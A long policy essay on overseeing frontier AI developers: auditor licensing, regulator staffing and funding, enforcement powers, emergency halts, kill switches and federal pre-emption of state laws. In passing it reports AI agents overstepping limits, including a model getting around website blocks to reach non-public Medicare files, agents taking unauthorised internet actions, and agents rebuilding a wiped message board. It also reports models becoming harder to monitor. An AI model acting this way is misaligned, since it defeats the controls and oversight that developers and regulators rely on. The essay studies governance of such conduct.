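As of the committee's July analysis, California had never enacted an independent audit requirement for AI, although an early version of SB 53 contained one. The state's two new laws may therefore apply to few audits until the legislature requires some. One argument for regulating auditors before requiring audits is that industry groups had opposed earlier audit bills partly because AI auditing lacked standards and professional discipline, and a register of auditors begins to address that complaint. OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

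The federal draft would combine compulsory audits with licensed auditors. Auditors would also assess whether a developer's safety framework is adequate, whereas audits under the Illinois design mainly check compliance. But under all three designs, the developer would still choose its auditor. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, and letting them publish criticism of the developer as long as they protect confidential information. Those changes would still leave the choice of auditor to the developer.

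### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes a more ambitious version of licensing private verifiers. A government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to buy regulation from one of them but could choose which. The government would measure the results among each regulator's clients and withdraw the licence of any regulator that fell short.

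Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI. Private regulators could pay enough to attract specialists, and competition would reward those that found cheaper or better ways to detect danger. A developer could switch regulators if its current one demanded useless paperwork.

It could also change because another regulator was more lenient. Victor Manuel Bennett and colleagues (2013) found this pattern in vehicle emissions testing, using 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, and garages with more local competitors passed more of them. Garages that failed a car were more likely to lose the customer when there were other garages nearby.

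Hadfield and Clark reply that the government supervises the outcomes. A lenient regulator might gain clients for a while, but would lose its whole business once those clients caused more harm than the licence allowed. This works well for frequent harms, such as fraud or wrong medical advice, because the government can compare their rates across regulators. But catastrophes are too rare to compare this way. If each private regulator oversees two developers and no developer has caused a disaster, the government can't tell the careful regulators from the lucky ones. It would have to judge them by other evidence, such as near misses or how many planted faults they find.

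Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han (2023) modelled a regulatory market and found that paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire. Developers learn to behave when their regulator is watching closely, so the regulator earns less and stops investing in better methods. They recommend paying regulators routinely and withholding payment when they miss something they should have found. A government would then need its own way to find what regulators missed.

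The threat to withdraw a licence also has to be believable. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left only four firms able to audit the largest American companies. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to helping clients evade taxes, prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case, partly because they feared a conviction would reduce the four to three. A government with only three licensed AI verifiers would have the same difficulty withdrawing even one licence, unless it had a public team that could take over that verifier's clients.

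## The regulator's staff, money and powers

A public team that could take over a failed verifier's clients would need staff who understand frontier models, and it would need the legal power to make developers cooperate. *Capacity* is a regulator's ability to understand what it sees, which depends on its people, money, tools and access to information. *Authority* is its legal power to act on what it finds. A legislature can grant authority with a single vote, but an agency usually needs years to build capacity.

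### Bernard Madoff and Supreme Beef

The US Securities and Exchange Commission had ample authority over Bernard Madoff, a New York fund manager who ran a fraud for decades. It could demand his records, question him under oath and ask a court to close his business. The commission's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. Its staff, many of them inexperienced, never verified his supposed trades with a third party, a check that would have shown he wasn't trading. When Madoff confessed in December 2008, his customers' statements showed about $65 billion, most of it fictitious.

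The US Department of Agriculture had the opposite problem with Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground meat for school lunches. The department's first round of tests found salmonella in 47% of samples, against a limit of 7.5%. The company failed two more rounds, and in 1999 the department moved to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant. Supreme Beef sued. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department could not close a plant for failing these tests, because the meat might already have been contaminated when the company bought it.

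AI oversight can lack either enforcement powers or a body responsible for testing models. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute discovered that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet, but the institute tests models by agreement with developers and could not order Anthropic to change anything. California's attorney general can sue a developer under SB 53, but the act doesn't require any state office to test models.

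### How many people the job takes

Stein and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a public body auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU may need hundreds of full-time staff. They scaled the staffing of public bodies in the industries they used for comparison to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion. They call the figures rough and acknowledge that an industry's size does not necessarily determine how many audits it needs. The industry has since grown a great deal, but the number of leading developers has not kept pace, so updating only the revenue figure would probably give too large an estimate.

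Another way to estimate how many staff the regulator needs is to count its examinations of models. Stein and colleagues assume that gathering evidence about a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. Suppose that ten developers each release three models a year, that the regulator examines every model for four threats, and that each examination occupies 12 people for a month. That makes 120 examinations and 1,440 person-months of work a year, enough for 120 full-time staff. The regulator would need more people to read incident reports, visit developers' offices and draft orders.

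The kind of staff a regulator needs depends on how much of the examining it does itself. More than 70% of the FDA's audit team members are technical specialists, because the agency examines complicated products itself. A body that mainly supervises private auditors can manage with more generalists. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies also keep a pool of accredited outside experts, with contracts agreed in advance, for times when several new models or developers arrive at once.

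The existing bodies are small by comparison. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them work on the safety of general-purpose models, and the office also promotes research and investment. The Commission initially gave it €46.5 million. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and about £66 million a year. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation for the 2026 fiscal year. METR and Redwood's six-day investigation at OpenAI cost roughly $400,000 in AI agents alone. At that rate, the US centre's whole allocation would cover the agents for about 25 such investigations, with nothing left for salaries.

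Britain's testing institute is well funded but cannot compel developers to cooperate. The EU's AI Office has that power, but its staff must also cover many other tasks. The British institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but well below what a leading developer will pay the same person.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) warned that a proposed oversight framework relied on methods and staff that did not yet exist, including ways to measure loss of control and a supply of certified assessors. An agency with the budget to hire 300 people before those methods existed would have to assign many of them to research first. A legislature could therefore start with duties that need little new science, such as keeping logs and admitting inspectors, and add limits on a model's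 behaviour once testers can measure it.

### Appropriations, levies and user fees

A legislature can pay for a regulator through a yearly *appropriation* from general taxation. Elected politicians then control the budget, and the regulator does not depend on the companies it oversees for money. But the regulator cannot easily plan a five-year research programme or hire quickly after an unexpected advance in AI, and a hostile legislature can cut its budget without repealing the law.

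A *user fee* is a charge for a particular service, such as reviewing an application. In the 1980s and early 1990s, companies and patients complained that the FDA took years to review new drugs. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge manufacturers and use the money to hire more reviewers. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office. In the 2025 fiscal year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million. Fees now provide nearly half of the FDA's total budget.

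In return for the fees, the FDA commits to performance goals, which it negotiates with the industry every five years before Congress renews the fees. One goal is to review 90% of standard applications for novel drugs within ten months of accepting them. Among 222 new drugs, Downing and colleagues found that those approved close to a deadline had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others. Difficult cases may take longer, so this does not prove that reviewers rushed. Still, a regulator whose funding depends on meeting deadlines has a reason to stop asking questions as a deadline approaches.

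The 1992 act also restricted the fees to work done before a drug's approval. In 2002, Congress let the FDA use them to monitor the safety of drugs already on sale as well. An AI regulator that charged for each model review could likewise have plenty of money for the first review of a model and very little for monitoring it in the months afterwards.

A *levy* charges every company in an industry for the cost of supervision, whether or not the company applies for anything. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency collects a levy from the banks it examines and needs no yearly appropriation. An AI regulator with 300 staff, each costing $300,000 a year including computing, would cost $90 million a year. If the developers it covered had $100 billion in combined revenue, the levy would be 0.09% of that.

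A levy needs careful design. The European Commission charges very large online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income for their supervision, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. The same formula would exempt frontier developers in loss-making years, and several have made large losses while building some of the most capable models. Meta and TikTok challenged the charge, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting their fees because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court gave the Commission time to correct the mistake.

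A levy based on revenue or computing power would suit continuing oversight best, because the regulator would receive the same income whether or not it approved anything. But with so few developers, one company could pay a third of the budget. The legislature should fix the formula in the statute so that the regulator never has to negotiate the levy with that company.

### The enforcement pyramid

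Money and specialists are of limited use to a regulator that developers can ignore. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes a pyramid of powers with persuasion at the bottom, followed by a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the company's licence and, at the top, loss of the licence. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves up when a company refuses to comply, and moves back down when the company cooperates.

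The design suits a regulator that does not know at first why a company has broken a rule. The company may have misunderstood the rule, lacked the skill to follow it or decided that breaking it was profitable. Persuasion is enough for a company that made an honest mistake, and heavy punishment might make its staff less willing to share information. A company that is exploiting the regulator's patience will reveal this by refusing the early requests. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works better when the regulator visibly has severe sanctions in reserve.

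The steps also have to be close enough together for companies to believe the regulator will take the next one. If a regulator can only send a letter or close the company, managers may reasonably bet that it will never close the company over a late report.

The EU AI Act gives the Commission a fairly complete pyramid for general-purpose models:

| Step | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
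| Information request | Demand documents and other information about a model | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluation | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Corrective order | Require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk | When necessary; an order to reduce a risk needs serious, substantiated concern from an evaluation |
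| Removal from the market | Require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When necessary and appropriate |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For breaking the Act's rules, giving false information, refusing access or ignoring an order |

The Commission can impose the fine alongside any of the other steps, so a developer that refuses to answer the first request already risks 3% of its turnover. Removal from the market could cost much more. A developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU would lose as much from about eight weeks off the market there as it would pay in the maximum fine. European businesses that had built the model into their work would probably oppose removal, so the Commission would find it hard to order unless the danger was obvious. Restricting one tool or one group of users would often be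 easier to defend.

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black pointed out in 2008 that gradual escalation can be the wrong approach to a potentially catastrophic risk. A regulator that has seen a model copying itself to outside computers, for example, should not begin with a letter requesting compliance. The Commission would need the power to skip steps and staff who could recognise such a case quickly.

### The Commission's first questions

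The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and by November was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. According to Uuk, it asked about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about monitoring matters because if a developer can no longer follow how its model reaches a decision, some of the evidence behind its safety framework may have lost its value, even if no incident has occurred.

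The questions are an example of the lowest step. The Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect answer to a formal request under the Act, but not for one given in an informal exchange. It will also need the capacity to check the answers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts from a UN scientific panel's brief that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Officials working from a written summary could easily miss the same kind of sign.

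The civil-society groups behind the November open letter want the Commission to follow its requests with its stronger enforcement measures, up to market removal and fines. Going straight to a fine would make little sense if both companies answered fully and had repaired the faults. But the Commission can run its own evaluation, and doing so once, on a model involved in an incident, would show developers that it can check what they tell it.

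### Penalties in the American states

American states have fewer steps and much smaller fines. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and the attorney general has to sue to collect it. New York will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $600 million.

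A developer can lose more than the maximum penalty, because a lawsuit also brings bad publicity and a state could count several violations in one episode. The larger weakness is that there is no enforcement step between bad publicity and a court case. A corrective order can require a developer to repair a monitor or disconnect a tool, which none of the penalties in force in California does.

### New York City's hiring law

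New York City's Local Law 144 suggests that the size of a law's penalties can matter less than whether anyone looks for violations. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation, so a year of it could cost an employer more than $500,000.

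In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. An employer that keeps a manager nominally in charge may conclude that it need not publish an audit or a notice.

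The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had relied mostly on complaints and received only two in about two years. When auditors called the city's helpline to complain about a hiring tool, 75% of their test calls went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

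Both sets of reviewers applied the same law to the same 32 companies, so different penalties could not have caused the gap between their findings. The department lacked the technical knowledge to recognise violations, and it had not used the city's own technology experts. Larger fines would have changed little while it was finding one of every 17 cases.

The frontier laws avoid one of these weaknesses because coverage depends on a developer's computing use and revenue, which are harder to dispute than the role of a hiring tool. But they share another, because a state that waits for reports and has nobody who can tell a thorough risk assessment from a superficial one could easily conclude that every developer complies.

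### Australia's planned regulator

Australia has a chance to design capacity and authority together. On 10 November 2026 its government proposed six duties for frontier developers that want to operate in the country, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Developers would have to:

- secure their models during development and deployment
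- manage serious risks from the models
- permit independent evaluations
- report incidents quickly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- comply with standards that the government updates as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties" and work with the Australian AI Safety Institute. The government has not announced the amounts or a date for the legislation. The duty to permit evaluations goes further than California's current law, and the duty to follow updated standards could mean Parliament does not have to amend the statute for each new test. How well the arrangement works will depend on whether the regulator must respond to the institute's findings. If it does not have to, Australia could end up in the same position as Britain, which has good testers but no one bound to act on their results.

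The proposal came with a review of an incident on 18 June. An OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around website blocks and reached non-public files in a Medicare statistics portal. The government said the model obtained no personal details. It accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, which include considering a criminal offence of "failure to prevent".

Australia already has a failure-to-prevent offence for foreign bribery. A company is liable when someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar offence for AI would help a regulator with few specialists, because the developer would have to explain its safeguards and the state would not have to prove exactly how they failed. But a court would have to decide what counted as adequate, and the field has few settled standards.

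### OpenAI's own halts

Some dangers can cause harm before a regulator can impose a fine or win a court case. So far, every publicly known decision to halt frontier training has been made by the companies themselves. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning*, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the company kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller ones to test the safeguards. The company also stopped running frontier models for some research work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

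OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second halt, in which the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now has no live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Ordering a pause takes longer than the 35-second stop itself. Under the procedure OpenAI announced in August, its monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. So up to an hour can pass between detection and the stop. That is a great improvement on the days that one attack went on without the company's knowledge. The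 rule also rightly makes stopping a research run the default when nobody understands what is happening. It does not cover activity that the monitors miss, and Fortune notes that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its aims.

Stopping AI agents does not remove the cause of their misbehavior. OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents had misused and wiped their message board, but Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the agents built another board within days of the tests restarting. A halt gives people time to find the fault, so the conditions for restarting deserve as much attention as the means of stopping.

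OpenAI has promised to slow or stop any system that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. The two halts took time and money, and they make this promise more credible than an untested one. But OpenAI itself judged the evidence and decided when to stop and resume, and its rivals did not have to follow. In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The next month, Anthropic concluded that its own models had acted recklessly in real systems, which suggests that a company can misjudge its need for a pause even in good faith.

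### Who may order a stop

California is considering whether the state should be able to order the shutdown of a frontier model. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, asked officials to study a "kill switch" for these models, with an independent verification organization regularly checking that it works. The recommendations of 18 November call for developers to prepare verified shutdown procedures and for the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The legislature would still have to decide who can give the order, what evidence they need, how long the order lasts, and how a developer can appeal.

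Britain's workplace safety law has let inspectors stop dangerous work in factories and on oil platforms since 1974. An inspector who believes an activity risks serious personal injury can issue a *prohibition notice*, which can take effect at once. The company has 21 days to appeal to a tribunal, and the activity stays prohibited in the meantime unless the tribunal directs otherwise.

Inspectors sometimes make mistakes. In 2013 they issued a notice banning the use of stairways on a Chevron platform in the North Sea because the metal looked dangerously corroded. Chevron later had the metal tested, and it passed. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held that a tribunal could consider such later evidence, and the notice was cancelled. Chevron had to close the stairs first and prove its case afterwards, which is tolerable when a ban affects only stairways.

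For a frontier model the cost of a mistaken halt can be much larger, so the evidence should become stronger as the halt gets longer. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *H* the harm that a halt would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the halt. Stopping is worthwhile when:

*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose a dangerous training run would cause $10 billion in harm and halting a run costs $20 million a day. A two-day halt costs $40 million and is justified if the chance that the run is dangerous exceeds 0.4%. A 60-day halt costs $1.2 billion and is justified only if the chance exceeds 12%. Officials can't estimate the chance this precisely, but the comparison supports letting them order a short halt on reasonable suspicion and requiring test results for a long one.

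The harm a stop order causes also depends on what it stops. Pausing a research run mainly affects the developer, but shutting down a public model could interrupt work in hospitals and power companies, which could injure people. Ordering the developer to return to the previous version, or to disconnect the model from outside computers, may remove the danger while causing much less harm.

A sensible statute might let a named official, advised by technical staff, halt a specific system for 72 hours by giving written reasons. The order would then lapse unless the agency obtained independent tests and a judge's approval to extend it. The time limit would protect developers from an official who used the power as punishment or forgot to lift an order. It would also force the agency to keep testers on call, because it could not hire them and build a case for an extension in three days.

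Developers might report fewer problems if each report could lead to a shutdown. One remedy, based on the pyramid, is for the state to order a halt only when a developer refuses to pause voluntarily or its pause is clearly inadequate. A developer that stopped promptly and let inspectors in would keep more control over what happened next.

Whoever holds the power to stop an AI system should practise using it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". A realistic drill would check whether AI agents had started work on other companies' computers, since turning off the developer's own machines would not stop that work.

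### Capping AI that builds its successor

California's recommendations also include a power to cap *recursive self-improvement*, which the governor describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. The worry is that each model could build the next faster than people can check it, so officials would understand a model's dangers only after several newer generations had been built.

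A developer could easily get around the words "without human input" by having one engineer approve each stage of a process that no engineer could follow. A numerical cap would avoid this problem, but the Institute for Security and Technology's warning applies here too, because nobody has an agreed way to measure how much a model contributes to its successor. The share of code a model writes is a poor measure, since routine code may matter far less than one good idea for an experiment.

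Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long they take to build a system alongside how long others take to check it. A legislature could turn this into a limit by forbidding developers to start training a system with a new model's help until examiners have finished checking that model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* already accepts the related principle that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

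Such a limit would work without a measure of self-improvement, but the developer's research could move only as fast as the examiners completed their checks. If the agency had too few staff, companies would lose months waiting and would press the legislature to drop the requirement.

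## How oversight survives political change and industry influence

Politicians who create a safety regime have often left office before anyone can tell how well it works. Their successors may keep it, repeal it, or leave the law in force but stop funding the staff. Political scientists have studied what makes each outcome more likely, and American AI policy since 2023 is a small test of their findings.

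### Why some reforms hold

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik of Brown University traced what happened to major US reforms after Congress passed them, including airline deregulation, cuts to farm subsidies and changes in how the government buys goods. He concluded that a reform lasts when it breaks up the old network of agencies, committees and interest groups, and when companies and citizens make plans that depend on the new rules.

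Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled American air fares and decided which airlines could fly each route. Congress phased out those powers and closed the board at the end of 1984. By then airlines had rebuilt their networks around hub airports, and new low-cost carriers had entered the market. Anyone who wanted the old system back would have had to recreate the agency and persuade those companies to write off their investments.

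In 1996 Congress replaced many farm subsidies with payments that would shrink over seven years, but the farm lobby and the agriculture committees stayed as they were. When crop prices fell in 1998, Congress approved emergency payments, and in 2002 it restored subsidies linked to prices.

The timing of costs and benefits also affects whether a law survives. A 1988 law added new benefits to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, older people protested that they had to pay immediately for benefits they would receive later. Congress repealed the law in 1989.

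Some reforms survive only in part. In *How to sustain reforms*, Kelman (2008) recounts Patashnik's assessment of the purchasing reforms that Kelman led in the 1990s. The reforms won over many career officials and new suppliers, and ended a tribunal for disputes over computer contracts. But members of Congress still gained more from exposing scandals than from rewarding sensible risks, so the attempt to make officials more enterprising never took hold.

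AI oversight has a more severe version of the Medicare problem. Developers bear the costs at once, while the main benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen. Yearly audits could create more visible supporters, such as audit firms, insurers that use the reports to set prices, and developers that have paid for compliance and don't want rivals to avoid it. None of them has much to defend until the duties begin. Illinois's audits start in 2028, so opponents have more than a year to repeal the requirement before anyone depends on it. The EU postponed its high-risk duties before they took effect.

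Patashnik chose a few cases whose outcomes he already knew, so they illustrate his theory more than they test it. The theory also explains only why reforms last, not whether they work. Audit firms would have the same financial reason to defend a useless audit as a useful one.

### How often agencies disappear

In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) followed US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He found that 62% had ended by 1997 and that the risk of termination rose when an agency's opponents gained power. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives a slightly lower figure from the same study, 251 of 426 agencies, or 59%.

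In 1976, Herbert Kaufman reached a much more reassuring result. He found that only 27 (15%) of 175 agencies that existed in 1923 had gone by 1973. However, his method missed any agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973. New agencies are more relevant to AI, so Lewis's figure is the better guide, although another office may take over some of an agency's functions when it closes.

One agency on Lewis's list was the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on scientific questions. Republicans won both houses in 1994 and stopped funding the office the next year, but they never repealed the 1972 statute that created it. A legislature that wants to protect an AI regulator therefore needs to protect the regulator's funding as well as the law that creates it, for example through a levy on developers.

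Lewis found in a later paper, *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, that agencies more insulated from the president, such as commissions whose members serve fixed terms, tend to last longer. Insulation may not be the whole cause, since Congress may insulate the agencies it cares about most. Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, found that presidents who create agencies on their own authority give them less insulation than Congress does. Presidential action is the quickest way to set up an agency, but it therefore tends to produce one that the next president can easily control.

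### Orders, statutes, commissions and contracts

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government when they trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute without a statute, and in June 2025 the department renamed it CAISI and changed its priorities.

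The renamed centre kept testing models, and OpenAI and Anthropic continued to work with it under voluntary agreements that began in 2024. These agreements had the weakest legal protection of the three, but they survived because both the companies and the new administration found them useful.

| Form | How to end it | How to weaken it without ending it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president signs another order | Officials give it low priority |
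| Federal statute | Congress passes a new one, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and the president signs it or two-thirds of both houses override a veto | Congress cuts the budget; the agency leaves posts empty or defines its duties narrowly |
| Independent federal commission | The same as for a statute | The president leaves seats empty or tries to dismiss members |
| Contract or voluntary agreement | Either side withdraws as the terms allow, or declines to renew | The developer narrows what the evaluators can examine |

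Independent commissions have become less secure than their design suggests. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several commissions while their legal challenges continued. After one such dismissal, the National Labor Relations Board spent most of the year without enough members to decide cases. An agency led by a single official, with a deputy who can take over automatically, would at least avoid that problem.

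A state can entrench a commission more deeply by creating it through a ballot initiative. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed initiative for a seven-member AI Safety Commission. The commission would have its own fund and could certify companies, delay some expansions of AI capability and issue emergency orders. California's legislature cannot change a statute that voters have passed unless the voters agree or the statute allows it. This would protect the commission from a hostile governor and legislature, but correcting a mistake in its founding text might have to wait until the next election.

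Events can revive a policy as well as end it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a marked change in the Trump administration, whose officials had dismissed warnings about AI and national security until Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking ability in April 2026. By 1 June the White House had issued an executive order on AI security, which the next president could revoke just as quickly.

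### Should federal law replace state law?

A federal law can displace state laws on the same subject, which is called *pre-emption*. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to halt state AI rules without replacing them with comparable federal rules. The Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium by 99 votes to 1 that July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Republicans tried again in November, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), but that attempt also failed.

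The 2026 proposals offered federal duties in exchange for limits on state regulation. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would bar states from regulating model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, labour and civil society groups. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that it took so much power from the states that it would do more harm than good.

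Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer:

- Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents.
- Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit.
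- Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also hire a licensed verification organisation to assess continuously whether their safeguards are adequate.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for the frameworks. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional suspension order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after finding danger again.

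In return, states could no longer impose their own requirements that developers be transparent about catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits or report incidents. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States would keep their general laws, protections for children and rules on how businesses use AI.

There is a good case for this exchange, because a frontier model reaches every state at once and three state offices would compete for the same few specialists. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. On paper, the bill is also stricter than the state laws, with continuous assessment, power to suspend a model and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that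 had opposed the June draft, supported the July bill after the sponsors narrowed its displacement of state laws (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*).

The main objection is that if a later administration left the new post of Under Secretary vacant, the state duties would remain blocked and nobody would be doing the work. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, who would have none of the insulation that Lewis linked to longer-lived agencies. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill never mentions CAISI, which the June draft would have established in law.

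The Under Secretary could also issue rules raising the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. An official could reduce the number of companies covered without asking Congress, while adding companies would apparently take a new statute, as it does in California.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects that the bill would end state safeguards immediately, while the audit market would take years to develop, and that it gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Another LessWrong essay, *Congress moves at tech pace*, partly disputes the whistleblower objection. It says employees could use the bill's confidential incident channel but would have no protection against losing their jobs afterwards, which the June draft had included.

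A rough calculation shows why several oversight regimes could be more durable than one. Suppose that any regime has a 30% chance of ceasing to work within ten years. The chance that three independent state regimes would all fail is then 0.3³, or 2.7%, compared with 30% for a single federal regime. Real state regimes aren't independent, because they share a template and face the same lobbyists, and one act of Congress could displace all three. But they would still give some protection against a change of government in Washington.

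Congress could keep much of that protection without permanent duplication. It could end the state duties only after the federal office had written its rules and licensed enough auditors, and restore them if the office later stopped operating. Developers would face some uncertainty about which rules applied, but they would lose the incentive to lobby for a federal office that didn't function.

### After the November elections

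Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after the House sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act.

A rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would let states add stronger protections than the federal ones. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the bill on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)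 and other groups had asked the Senate in September for such a floor and for binding standards set by the government.

Any bill still needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favour lighter rules, which he supports. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. A law that passes in 2027 will need Republican votes, and winning them may require overriding some state laws.

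### Capture and expertise

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each established company, while each customer loses too little to organise against it. In one test, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many lorries and where road competition threatened railways less.

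CSIS recalls that OpenAI publicly supported licences for powerful frontier models in 2023. The company may have wanted a costly licence to hold back smaller rivals, as Stigler's theory suggests, or it may have been concerned about the danger. Its support fits both explanations. Three years later, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) described OpenAI offering a complete federal framework while Washington was still looking for one. The proposal would have put recent and pending state laws into federal law. A company that supplies the first complete draft can influence which options lawmakers consider, even if every clause is reasonable.

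Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies might influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 direct advocacy and 10 influence over academic research. The experts worried mostly about missing or weak regulation, whereas Stigler had emphasised rules that protect established companies. Such interviews can help identify where to look for regulatory capture, but they can't measure how much has occurred.

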